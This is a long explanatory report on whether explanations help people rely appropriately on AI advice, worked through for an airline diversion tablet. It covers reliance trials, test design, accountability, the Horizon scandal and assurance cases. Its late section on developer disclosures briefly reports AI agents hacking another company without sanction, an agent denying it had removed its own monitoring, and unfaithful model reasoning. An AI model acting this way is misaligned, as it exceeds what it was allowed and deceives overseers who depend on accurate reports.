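Anyone who copied the system's answer every time would have scored 60%. On the logic questions, only the people who saw model-written explanations scored higher. Those who saw just the answer scored lower, mostly because they rejected so many right answers.

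These results are encouraging for explanations of verbal reasoning, but the trials were small. Twenty people received each kind of support, and each person saw four wrong answers, so every recovery rate is based on 80 attempts. The differences in recovery on the puzzles were not statistically significant (p = .055). On the logic questions, Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for recovery as for accuracy. That looks like a copying error, so the difference in accuracy is the safer finding. On the puzzles, the explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the wrong answers that people had to catch may have differed.

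The formula also shows why a result from a trial may not carry over to a better system. People improve on the system only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil:

(1 − *a*) × error recovery > *a* × (1 − agreement)

With 89.2% agreement and 47.5% recovery, this holds as long as the system is right less than about 81% of the time. If the system were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get 87% of the questions right, eight points fewer than the system alone. In practice they would probably behave differently. In their seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", where people may correct the algorithm less when it has a large advantage over them. The recruiters with the more accurate system also did worse. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Rejecting a sound proposal might mean some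 extra flying for a crew, while accepting an unsound one might put them on half a runway. An airline may therefore reasonably give up some agreement to get more recovery.

### When half the answers are wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers from a language model were right, four of which were, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments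 for and against it.

The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. We can use it to calculate a more useful rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With the one-sided argument, people accepted 66.0% of all answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong, so 29.0% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. Since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 58% of the wrong ones.

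| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

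Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But false trust, as they define it, was highest when people saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups knew equally little. Reasoning traces also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did. The traces raised acceptance of right answers, while two-sided arguments did that and also lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

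The second pattern is preferable where a wrong answer is dangerous, so the two-sided format is worth trying in a cockpit. But the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance, because 25 people saw only about 100 wrong answers in each group. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 21 points lower to 7 points higher.

People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the system reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, although a different model had written it after the system answered. They rated the reasoning trace lowest.

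### Earlier trials

Researchers have worried for several years that explanations persuade people whether or not the system is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported one of the larger early trials, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered law-school logic questions. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They also showed the comparison group the system's confidence, which many earlier studies had left out.

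On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system was right 84% of the time. When people saw the system's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, and adding an explanation left them at 88%. The average barely changed because explaining the system's top answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

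In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues instead tried to change how people approached the advice. They tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them make their own decision first. This reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did, but people tended to trust and like the designs less when they performed better with them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. A cockpit designer also has to consider the extra time this takes.

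Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI system to find the way out of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people overrelied on the system. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions, unlike in most earlier studies.

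Schemmer and colleagues' own 2023 experiment had a more typical result. Explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting incorrect advice. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a large meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. According to MIT Sloan, it found that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decision tasks but showed more promise on creative ones.

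### What newer work adds

Language models can write explanations in any tone, so researchers can now test persuasiveness directly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. One hypothesis the researchers registered in advance was that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate.

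None of the explanations made people more accurate. People with neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw the prediction alone. A later analysis suggested that neutral explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put people off a little, and also slowed them down. So a developer can't make an explanation safe just by keeping its tone neutral.

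*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people following more of the right advice. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and the explanations didn't measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

Most trials give people one answer to judge at a time. In real work, people also decide whether to let a system act before they know what it will do, which is called delegation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions with 23 experienced trivia players, who formed teams with 16 different AI systems over 24 games. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer immediately without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The players could prevent this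 by muting the AI teammate. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, but only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. Most came too late, after the AI teammate had already had the chance to lose points. Crews with a Level 2B system would face a similar problem, with worse consequences.

On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. They were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two suggestions. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This is one of the few positive results from people who were good at the task, but the explanations weren't assigned at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been answering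 easier questions.

When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. Research from MIT suggests how this can happen. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a mathematical model of advice that partly repeats what a person already knows. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of the new information in it, minus the harm people do by misusing it. If the harm is larger, people would decide better without the advice. The overlap between the two parties is

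overlap = (facts behind the advice that the person already has) / (all facts behind the advice)

People who ignore the overlap count the same facts twice. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Considered alone, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag a patient using independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if both rely on the same X-ray and the system flags exactly the patients the doctor does, its agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who took that agreement for independent confirmation would greatly overestimate the chance of disease.

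In the model, advice always helps when there is little overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes decisions worse, and only a much stronger one improves them. With high overlap, people never benefit from the advice, though a strong enough system would do better deciding alone. MIT publicised the work in November 2026, and WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* adds that some undertrust can help by offsetting the double counting. These are mathematical results, not a trial, so someone still needs to test whether warning people about shared evidence works. A source line on the tablet, such as "Runway length from the same chart you have open", would be easy to test.

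### Whether the person can check the answer

These results look contradictory, and those in Raees and Papangelis's review are also mixed. Seven of its studies found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no explicit effect. Fok and Weld (2023) give the best account of this pattern in *In Search of Verifiability*, where they argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, finding the exit of a maze takes a long time, but following a marked path takes seconds, and if the path runs through a wall, the person can see at once that it is wrong. By contrast, when a system predicts whether a borrower will default, a list of the factors that mattered most doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

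Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five where it did, the person and the system together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 had this outcome, and in those three, people did as well when shown just the system's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but they decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. A fairer test is how well the idea explains studies they hadn't seen.

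*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the clearest support. Its 210 participants played someone telling an AI system which puzzle piece to place. They could see the target pattern but usually not what the system had done. They then said whether they would accept its move.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
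|---|---|---|
| The system's usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model itself was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the usual message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. With the description, they accepted far fewer wrong moves and just as many right ones. It didn't explain why the system had chosen the piece, but people could compare it with the target. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, chose where to put them. When the doubts were placed based on the model's own uncertainty instead, people rejected many more right moves and caught fewer wrong ones. A warning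 in the wrong place can therefore be worse than a plain description. However, participants only said what they would do and didn't face the consequences.

The idea also fits the persuasion study and the visual puzzles. Nobody can verify a student's exam result from a paragraph about study habits, and people solving the puzzles had to translate sentences into shapes before they could check anything. The trivia players, by contrast, could compare a cited clue with the question.

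The logic questions fit this idea less well. Based on the trial by Bansal and colleagues, Fok and Weld had judged that written explanations of such questions don't let people verify the answer, but Cohen and colleagues got their best results with the same kind of question. They also reused the earlier study's expert-written explanations, which helped much less than the model's own. One possible reason is that the experts had written the most convincing argument they could for each wrong option, while the model may have left visible gaps when it argued for a wrong answer. If so, whether people can check an answer depends on the particular explanation as well as the kind of task, which makes the idea harder to use for prediction.

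Palod and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because they deliberately chose questions whose answers participants couldn't verify. Yet every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often participants accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Perhaps participants could check a single step, such as a unit or a sign, without being able to solve the whole problem. Fok and Weld say that partial verification can be enough, but a looser definition of verification means their argument rules out fewer results.

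It still gives designers a useful way to find weak explanations. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the system says which exit is nearest and marks the path to it. The path proves that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. To check that, people need to see the paths to all three exits. The explanation "longer landing margin" has the same defect. A crew can verify that Northfield has the longer margin and still not know whether it is the better choice, because that also depends on how Eastmere compares on everything else.

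Fok and Weld also say that faithfulness matters much less than verifiability for a single decision. This is right when the crew can check the whole answer in time. In 90 seconds they can't, so they have to accept part of the ranking unchecked, and then it matters a great deal whether the stated reason is the one that produced the ranking.

Before paying for a full trial, an airline can test the condition cheaply by showing ten pilots some wrong proposals with their explanations, telling them that each proposal contains a fault, and timing how long they take to find it. If pilots who know there is a fault can't find it in 90 seconds, busy crews who haven't been told are unlikely to notice it in that time.

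### A test protocol

The airline should take its scenarios from real diversions and keep the pressures that would make checking difficult, including the checklist and the 90-second limit. The unsound proposals should contain errors the system could make, such as a missing runway notice or a ranking determined by hotels. A panel of experienced pilots should decide beforehand which proposals are sound, using only what a crew could have known at the time, so that a lucky landing doesn't make a bad decision look good. Where the panel disagrees, the airline can study how crews reason, but it shouldn't count either choice as an error.

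The participants should be the airline's own line pilots, working in pairs, who did not help design the display. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices, and results from novices may not carry over to experienced pilots.

If the system is wrong one time in 20 in the test, as it might be in service, each crew would need 80 scenarios to meet four errors, but if it is wrong half the time, crews soon become more suspicious than they would be in flight. Twelve scenarios with four unsound proposals is a reasonable compromise, as long as nobody tells the crews the error rate or gives them the right answer after each scenario. The airline can then put the measured agreement and recovery into the formula with the system's real accuracy. Because crews may relax when errors are rare, it should also run a few long sessions in which a single unsound proposal follows many sound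 ones.

What the airline can learn depends on which groups it compares:

| Group | What the crew see | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No system | The usual charts, weather and notices | Whether the system helps at all |
| Proposal only | "Northfield" | What the explanation adds |
| Proposal and explanation | "Northfield", the deciding criterion and any omission | The design under test |
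| Proposal and empty reason | "Northfield, best overall option" | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of a reason |
| Figures only | Flight time, margin and weather for each airport, with no ranking | Whether crews choose as well for themselves |

If the airline can run only two groups, both should see the system's proposal, and only one should see the explanation. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, unaided people got 24.6% right, and every group that saw the system's answer got more than half right. Anyone who compared only the explanation group with the unaided group would have credited the explanation with a gain that came from the answer alone.

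The number of crews depends on the smallest improvement that would matter. To compare two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the usual standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent decisions. If the explanation is meant to cut acceptance of unsound proposals from 50% to 30%, *n* is 91. Decisions by the same crew resemble each other, however, so four of them carry less information than four decisions by different crews. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the airline needs 1.6 times as many, which comes to 37 crews per group. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% it would need 154. On the same assumptions, a group of 20 people who each see four wrong answers can reliably show only a difference of about 26 points. Many of the published trials are therefore too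 small to find the improvements a buyer might hope for.

The airline should write down the pass mark before the trial. It needs at least three parts: a minimum fall in acceptance of unsound proposals, a maximum fall in acceptance of sound ones, and a limit on time and missed checklist steps. Without the second part, a display that made crews reject everything could pass. The airline also has to allow for chance when it tests the third requirement set earlier, that 95% of crews decide within 90 seconds, and others like it. If 18 out of 20 crews succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of crews would succeed, the airline needs 29 crews with no failures, or 46 with one.

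Several mistakes can spoil an otherwise careful trial:

- Counting rejection as success. A crew that turns down Northfield and picks a worse airport has avoided overreliance without recovering from the error. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can tell perfectly when a system is right, which is only 10% of the time. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so they end up with 82% and 55%.
- Comparing rates that have different denominators. Gor and colleagues report that AI misled their players only 1.7% of the time, but this counts every question the players first got right, including those where the AI agreed with them. When both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, the figure rose above 10%.
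- Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". In a small trial it may only mean that there were too few crews to tell.
- Measuring many things and reporting the best. If the airline tests 20 outcomes of a useless explanation, one of them will look significant on average.
- Testing a version that crews won't use. If the developer rewords the explanation or updates the model after the trial, the airline has to repeat at least the parts that the change could affect.

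## What developers and deployers owe the people who work with the system

If the crew accept the tablet's proposal of Northfield and then find half the runway closed, an inquiry can question the captain, who had about 90 seconds to decide, but it can't question or penalise the tablet. Unless the developer and the airline also have to answer for the proposal, the captain will take all the blame despite knowing the least about the system.

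The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gives a reason for holding institutions accountable. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, and polls can show whom people trust but not who deserves it. In daily life we judge people's honesty and competence by dealing with them. We can't do that with distant institutions and specialised expertise, so we need indirect evidence, which audits and other systems of accountability are supposed to provide. These systems should also give people a reason to perform well, by attaching consequences to poor performance.

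O'Neill was talking mainly about financial auditors, but her argument also applies to AI systems, which penalties can't deter. The captain can't judge the tablet's honesty, but someone can audit the developer's tests and sue the airline. Audits and legal liability are still needed when the system explains itself on the screen. As Duenser and Douglas point out, users still have to trust the developer that the explanation accurately represents how the system works. They add that when a system causes a bad decision, its developers are ethically responsible.

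O'Neill also raises the best objection. Many systems of accountability distort the work they are meant to improve, because people watch "the boxes and not the patient". Others produce reports that outsiders can't use. An airline could easily end up with a 300-page manual that satisfies its lawyers but contains nothing a captain can use. So each duty has to make the developer or the airline perform better, and it also has to help the crew decide when to rely on the system.

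We can hold the developer of the diversion system to its duties to test the system, publish its known faults and respond when it fails, even if a particular error surprised everyone. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", where sometimes nobody is to blame, because their makers can't predict everything the machines will do. But the developer can carry out these duties without predicting every ranking.

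When a system fails, the blame tends to fall on the person nearest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Developers and deployers can make this less likely by dividing the duties in advance.

### Dividing the duties

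The duties below are divided between the developer, which knows how the system behaves in tests, and the airline, which controls the conditions in which crews use it. European law will require some of these duties for high-risk systems, but the airline would have to write most of them into its contract and procedures.

| Who owes it | Duty | What it means for the diversion system | Evidence that the duty is met |
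|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tested accuracy by type of case | Separate results for hydraulic failures, medical emergencies and closed airports | Test cases that an outsider can rerun |
| Developer | Known failures | "The ranking ignores traffic diverted from other airports" | A dated list that includes faults found by other airlines |
| Developer | Limits of use | "Not tested with damaged flight controls" | The tablet withholds or marks proposals outside the limits |
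| Developer | What explanations do and don't show | "The reason shown decided the ranking. It doesn't show that the weights are sensible" | Faithfulness tests, and pilots who can state the limit |
| Developer | Notice of changes | A list of cases in which the new version proposes a different airport | Both versions' results on the same cases |
| Airline | Training | Practice in rejecting bad proposals | How many errors pilots catch, not how many attended |
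| Airline | Time to check | One pilot free to look at the proposal | Timed simulator sessions |
| Airline | Authority to override | Crews can reject a proposal without asking anyone | Crews do reject proposals, and don't suffer for it |
| Airline | Protection from blame | An inquiry starts from what the crew could have known | A written policy, and how the airline has applied it |
| Airline | A route for reporting faults | A short report after landing | How long pilots wait for an answer |

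Reporting accuracy for each type of case matters because a good average can hide a bad result. Suppose the developer tests the system on 1,000 cases, finds that it proposes a sound airport in 960, and advertises 96% accuracy. Only 20 of those cases involve a hydraulic failure, and the system gets 14 of them right, or 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The captain with the failed hydraulics needs the 70% figure and its uncertainty, because the overall 96% is of very little use in that situation.

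The developer and the deployer will share some responsibilities. If the airline asked for passenger handling to have a weight of 0.3, it can't blame the developer for a ranking that puts hotels ahead of flight time, but the developer may still have a duty to point out that consequence. The contract should record who chose each weight and who approved it, because after an accident each party is likely to remember the other as responsible.

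An airline can decide how the crew use their limited time in an emergency. For example, it could have a dispatcher check the runway at the proposed airport while the pilots work through the checklist. If it can't find anyone to do this, it should question whether the system should rank airports at all.

Formal authority to override can also mean little in practice. Suppose captains have to write two pages after landing if they reject a proposal, but nothing if they accept it. Tired captains will accept more proposals. The airline should ask for the same brief record either way.

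Protection from blame should have limits. If the tablet displayed "Northfield: half of runway closed" and the captain accepted without looking, the captain bears some of the blame, but the crew bears none if the notice never reached the tablet and they had no time to find it elsewhere. The difficult cases involve a general warning such as "Check all information before accepting". A crew can't check everything in 90 seconds, so the warning mainly shifts blame onto them, and the airline shouldn't count it against them in an inquiry.

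Aviation has long treated honest mistakes leniently so that people will report them, though one may object that pilots who escape blame will become careless. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others since 1976, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional breach if the person reports it within ten days. Reports about the diversion system should go to the developer as well as the airline, because another airline's crew may soon encounter the same fault.

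### Horizon

The British Post Office shows what happens when an organisation neglects nearly all of these duties. Its Horizon system was accounting software, not AI, supplied by Fujitsu and introduced from 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters, most of them self-employed. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable. Many paid the difference from their savings, and the Post Office prosecuted others for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Law Gazette says that more than 900 were convicted between 1999 and 2015, though other reports give this as the number prosecuted.

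The shortfalls shown in branch accounts were often wrong. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* recounts that in December 2019 the High Court found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors, and subpostmasters who rang the helpline were often told that nobody else had the problem.

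Better explanations from Horizon would probably not have been enough for the subpostmasters, because software that records a transaction twice without detecting the mistake can't give the duplicate as the reason for a shortfall. They needed the transaction records, the log of known errors and an investigator who didn't stand to gain from their payments. The Post Office acted as investigator and prosecutor in cases where it was also the supposed victim.

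A change in English law made this worse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, as the Post Office had wanted, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

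In principle this presumption is weak. Counsel explains that a defendant needs rather little evidence to rebut it, and that the prosecution must then prove the computer's reliability to the criminal standard. But that evidence is usually on somebody else's computer. A subpostmaster who said "I didn't take the money, so the system must be wrong" had no way to show where it had gone wrong.

Peers have tried to abolish the presumption. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. Her revised amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026) would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew it on 10 March because the government preferred to change the rules of court.

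That change has been slow and looks modest. The minutes in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record that the Committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. Members worried about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove that a computer worked in every case that uses its output. The Committee's agenda describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so adopting it would not remove the presumption. The draft would amend the part of the rules on hearsay, but the rules that the Committee made on 29 June, most of which took effect in October, left that part unchanged, so the presumption still stood.

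The Committee's worry is reasonable, because many trials involve phone records or card payments. But Chakrabarti's amendment largely addressed it by admitting evidence that nobody disputed. Lord Arbuthnot also told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

In the same debate, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people can contest what a system produced if they have no proper access to it. Her question applies to AI as much as to accounts. For the captain, proper access means the record of what the tablet received, calculated and displayed. The requirement set earlier gives this record to investigators and the airline's safety staff. After Horizon, the crew and their representatives should be able to get it too, without having to persuade the airline first.

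### Building an assurance case

Evidence scattered across test reports, contracts and training records is hard for anyone to judge as a whole. An assurance case puts it into one structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. Developers of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written such cases for decades, usually about safety. A case has four parts:

- a claim, which states what the system achieves, for whom and in what conditions
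- an argument, which says why the claim follows from smaller claims or from evidence
- evidence, such as test results and records
- doubts, which are specific ways in which the claim could be false despite the evidence

Older assurance cases often leave out the doubts. Newer methods, such as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, treat doubts as an essential part of the case and call them "defeaters". Whoever writes the case has to state each defeater and either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk.

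For the diversion system, the top claim might be: "When two-pilot crews at this airline have to divert after a technical failure, version 4 of the system helps them choose a sound airport within 90 seconds more often than charts and notices alone." The argument is that this claim holds if all five smaller claims below hold. The evidence is invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
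| The proposals are usually sound | A panel of pilots approved 960 of 1,000 test proposals | Only 20 tests involved a hydraulic failure |
| The reason shown decided the ranking | Making the airports equal on that criterion reversed their order in every test | The airline may be running different software from the version tested |
| The tablet flags missing information | It gave a warning every time the tester disconnected a source of data | Information can be missing even if the source is connected |
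| Crews follow sound proposals and reject unsound ones | A simulator trial of the kind described in the previous section | Crews met more errors in the trial than they will in service |
| All this stays true in service | Records of software versions, faults and overrides | Airports, data and crews' habits also change |

Suppose that Northfield's staff have closed half the runway but haven't yet sent out the notice. The tablet is still receiving notices about 30 other airports, so it detects no fault and gives no warning. The third claim is now false, although every piece of evidence for it is true. The tests showed that the tablet detects when a data source goes silent, but the argument also relied on an unstated assumption that information is missing only when a source goes silent.

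Once someone writes this down, the airline can narrow the claim to "The tablet flags a lost connection", which is honest but leaves the crew at risk. It can also have the dispatcher radio Northfield and ask about the runway before the crew commit to landing there. This check takes very little effort and protects the crew in a way that more work on the explanation would not have.

The first claim is also doubtful for an aircraft with failed hydraulics, because the system passed 96% of all tests but was right in only 14 of the 20 that involved this failure. The developer could run more of these tests, or the airline could turn off the ranking after a hydraulic failure until the developer has done so. If neither happens, the case as a whole fails for this emergency, however accurate the explanations are.

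If we are 95% confident in each of the five smaller claims, and they are independent, we should be only 77% confident that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Describing the support for each claim as "strong" can lead readers to overlook this. These percentages are rough judgements, so they are best used to show which claim most needs another test.

### Patterns, and who should review a case

Few airlines will want to design an argument from scratch. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli, 2020) provides a reusable pattern. Anyone using the pattern must show that a system uses a suitable method of interpretation and presents the result in a suitable format, at the right time, in the right setting and for the right audience. In 2022, Christopher Burr and David Leslie proposed using assurance cases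 for ethical goals too, including explainability and fairness.

If a developer offered a saliency map to a pilot on final approach, Ward and Habli's pattern would quickly show that both the format and the audience were wrong. The pattern is less suited to showing whether people make better decisions, so anyone using it should add a claim about that and support it with a trial. It can also become a box-ticking exercise, since someone can follow the structure by filling in "Audience: pilots" and "Timing: real time" without providing any evidence.

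Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because authors who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case when one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". The independent adviser had supported the safety case without properly reading the manufacturer's reports.

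Reviewers therefore need more than independence. Those reviewing the diversion case should include an engineer from outside the developer, with access to the software and the raw test results, and line pilots, who are more likely to know that runway notices arrive late. The reviewers should look for a situation in which the top claim is false, and the airline should pay them the same whether or not they find one. They also need the power to stop the system going into service, although in aviation the regulator would make the final decision.

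The pilots on the fleet also need a version of the case they can use. One page with the top claim, the limits and the remaining doubts would help them more than the complete case, which investigators and regulators can keep. O'Neill's second test is whether people can use what they are given, and a technically excellent case can still fail it.

### What AI developers disclose

If the tablet runs on another company's language model, its developer depends on that company for some of the evidence. The main source is the system card, which leading AI developers publish with a new model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. System cards contain real results, including unflattering ones such as the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, but they describe a general-purpose model. A card won't show how often the model summarises a diversion correctly, so the tablet's developer has to test that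 itself.

Davies and Bearman checked how much three leading developers disclose about whether anyone can monitor their models' reasoning. Their audit, published in November 2026, covers documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to the middle of October. They propose five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning traces and check relevant details of the model's architecture
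- how easily a person can read the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how the model scores on a set of tests for faithfulness
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system
- how much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone

Davies and Bearman rate all three companies "full" on the last of the five indicators and "partial" on the other four. A partial rating can mean that a company tested only one subject area, put the results in a research paper rather than the system card, or released summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind, for example, doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports, but has studied faithfulness in separate research.

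The ratings measure disclosure, not quality, so a company could report all five in full and still have a model that scores badly on each. Most of the results come from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Davies and Bearman want the audit repeated with deeper access, either by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification organisation. There is some precedent, because developers gave the evaluation organisation METR access to internal models and raw traces for a pilot study.

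A good result on these indicators wouldn't show that a safeguard is in use, either. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what Davies and Bearman consider arguably the most significant known case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning traces would probably have caught them if it had been running. A buyer should ask both how well a monitor works and when it is on.

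The indicators also concern monitors that look for misbehaviour, and none of them measures whether a person at work can tell a good answer from a bad one. That is the central question for the airline, which still needs its own trial to answer it.

OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines as safety arguments based on evidence. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. This improves on a list of test scores because the developer has to explain why the scores justify the decision. How much a safety case should reassure anyone else depends on whether they can read it and who reviewed it. OpenAI's cases also address the risk from the model, so an airline couldn't use one in place of a case about crews and diversions.

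### Published rules for how models should behave

Developers also publish rules for what their models should say about themselves. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, the company describes the character and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to mislead people about its reasoning. The reasoning Claude writes before an answer may be exploratory, but the answer should follow from it, and it should reflect how Claude actually reached that answer.

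OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says a model should be open about its knowledge, confidence, abilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user would find them surprising. The model should express uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does. The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer best and a confident wrong answer worst, and it ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even a hedged one. This ranking suits a cockpit, where a crew told "I can't rank these airports" can still use their charts, while a wrong proposal could waste minutes they need.

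These documents are useful because they give people a standard to base complaints on. When an OpenAI agent denied having removed its monitoring, nobody had to argue about whether such a denial was acceptable. But the documents describe how a model is intended to behave, and a model can fall short. Anthropic's own tests, for example, still find unfaithful reasoning in its models. Citing either document in an assurance case as evidence of how a model behaves would be a mistake.

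| What the developer publishes | What it amounts to | What the airline still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A constitution or model specification | A promise about behaviour | How often the model keeps it |
| A system card | Evidence from the developer's own tests | Tests of the airline's task |
| A safety case | An argument for releasing the model | The case itself, its doubts and its reviewers |
| A report by outside evaluators | Evidence from people with less at stake | What they had access to, and which version they tested |

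An airline can test a developer's promise that "the model expresses uncertainty when it matters" by running the system on 200 diversions, half of them with conflicting weather reports, and counting how often the tablet's text mentions the conflict. If the developer won't accept a pass mark for that count, the airline has good reason not to rely on the promise.

### Updates that break what users have learned

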